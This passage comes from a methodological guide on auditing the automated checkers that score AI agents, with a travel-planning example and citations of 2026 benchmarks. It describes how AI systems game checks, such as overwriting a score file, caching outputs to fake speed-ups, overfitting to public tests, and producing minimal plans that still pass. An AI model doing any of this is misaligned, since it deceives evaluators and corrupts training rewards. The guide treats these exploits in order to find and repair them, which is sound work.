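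### Cheap passes, repairs and new models

The auditor also gives a strong language model the rules and asks it to pass with as little useful planning as possible. It succeeds on 37 of the 40 requests with a late flight out, an early flight back, a hotel and one suitable restaurant. These plans contain no attractions because no rule requires any.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked their own checkers in this way while building a benchmark of long coding tasks. One attack used a background process to overwrite the file that held the score. Another made an encryption function appear 194 times faster by storing its outputs and returning them when inputs repeated. The reference solution was only 38 times faster. After each successful attack, they added a check and tested it on both the attack and the reference solution.

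Any repaired checker has to be run on the valid plans again. Abrich added a rule to count the payment requests and a similar one for a task about a music queue. The new rules rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs. They also passed 13 earlier agent runs that the original checker had accepted. Those 13 passes are evidence that the repaired checker still accepts what the original accepted, but they don't show that it accepts every valid solution.

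Auditors can reuse the known and broken plans for a new model, but they have to repeat the blind review and the attack. If the company's next agent passes the checker on 850 of 1,000 requests, and reviewers judge 60% of the passes and 20% of the failures to be good, the agent has produced 540 good plans, slightly fewer than before.

### Checkers that are easier to audit

Hidden test variants make it harder to pass by memorizing answers or tuning a solution to the visible tests. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents can run some public tests while they work, but most tasks also have hidden ones. One agent wrote a web-page layout program that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. Only 2 public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden ones. The benchmark also includes well-known public tests with details changed, so a program can't pass by returning the published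 answers. Tests for a travel checker could use different dates or mark a museum as closed.

Zeng, Liu and Lin also have the grader rebuild each program from the agent's source code instead of running a finished file the agent supplies. A travel-plan checker could likewise look up each price and add up the cost itself, ignoring the total the agent reports. Wherever possible, they base the instructions and the tests on the same specification, so that the checker doesn't enforce a requirement the agent never saw. Experienced engineers compare the two before accepting a task.

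Someone who writes a checker after seeing how the reference solution was built may end up testing for that method. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses two language-model agents to avoid this when generating computer tasks. One agent writes scripts that create the starting state and the finished state. The other writes the checker from the task description and the two states, but can't see the scripts. The system accepts the checker only if it can tell the two states apart, so the reference solution is still used to test the checker.

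Some tasks are impossible because the rules contradict each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lets agents submit a formal proof that no program can meet a requirement, that several requirements conflict, or that the reference program is wrong. These proofs exposed several errors that manual review had missed. Similarly, a travel-planning agent could report that no trip fits the budget, and a solver could confirm it. Neither method can show that the rules are complete, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge for theirs.

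Finally, a checker's documentation should list the needs it doesn't test. Zhang and colleagues instruct the models that write their checkers to mark a requirement as unchecked when the available evidence can't show whether it was met, instead of inventing a test. If the travel database contains no information about stairs, the company should say that it doesn't check step-free access. Searching hotel descriptions for the word "accessible" would make the coverage table look better without testing whether a hotel has step-free access.

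### What to report

Gupta and Joshi (October 2026) propose a list of items for studies that train models with a checker's reward.

| Subject | Items to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version, coverage and settings for extracting answers; how finely it judges and how much output it allows; the grader used for the final evaluation, listed separately |
| Checker errors | False-accept and false-reject rates, or $J$, with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attacks on any language-model judge; the share of invalid responses |
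| Training | A trusted measure of correctness beside the reward; the final and best versions of the model; success in one attempt and in several; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | Models from more than one family; comparison with random rewards and rewards for format alone; tests newer than the model, with a check for memorized answers; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | How often the reward itself is right |
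| Data | Audited reference answers; training examples filtered by true success; published verdicts and code |

A checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers, rewritten in equivalent forms.

Someone who only tests an agent can leave out the items about training. For plans, the report should also include the coverage table, the reviewers' written standard and how often the reviewers agreed.

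### Costs and light audits

Human review is usually the slowest part of an audit. At ten minutes per plan, the company's two planners would need about 67 hours between them to each review 200 plans. Checking planted breaches is quicker. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), one expert reviewed 12 pairs of correct and defective programs in about an hour, but the expert was also an author and knew the proposed labels, so the review was not blind. Automated repair can cost less than human checking. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

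A light audit is enough when developers use the score only to find faults in their own agent, or when the rules define the whole task, as in classical planning. The auditor could run the checker on an empty plan, a reference plan, three other valid plans and, for each need, one plan that fails to meet it, then read 20 randomly chosen plans that passed. If a fifth of all passing plans are bad, a sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one. If none of the 20 is bad, the true share of bad plans among those that pass could still be as high as 14%.

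The full procedure is worth the money when the checker supplies a training reward, when an agent retries until it passes, or when customers or a public ranking depend on the score. In the first two cases, false accepts can multiply without anyone noticing.

### Wording the result

The wording of a result should match the evidence behind it. The company could make the claims below, listed from most modest to most ambitious.

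| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "70% of plans satisfied these seven rules." | The pass rate, the rules and the checker's version |
| "The rules caught 90 of 200 planted breaches, and four needs are unchecked." | The coverage table and the tests with broken plans |
| "About 55% of plans were good by our reviewers' standard." | Blind review of random passes and failures, weighted by their numbers, with an interval and the reviewers' agreement |
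| "The new agent writes more good plans than the old one." | The same review for both agents, with a difference too large for sampling error or the reviewers' disagreement to explain |
| "The agent plans as well as our staff." | Plans by staff for the same requests, mixed into the blind review |
| "Experts preferred the agent's plans." | Blind comparisons on a random sample of requests, including those where a plan broke a rule |
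| "Users preferred the agent's plans." | Users' own choices between plans, without knowing who wrote them |

A claim about preference doesn't imply the claims above it. Users may prefer an attractive plan without noticing that the museum is closed, so the company would still need the rule checks. Comparing preferences only between passing plans also leaves out every request on which an agent failed.

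If each user sees only one plan, the company can compare how often users accept each agent's plans, as long as it assigns users to agents at random. It should write "accepted" instead of "preferred", because no user compared the two agents' plans. To say that travellers enjoyed their trips, it would have to ask them after they got home.
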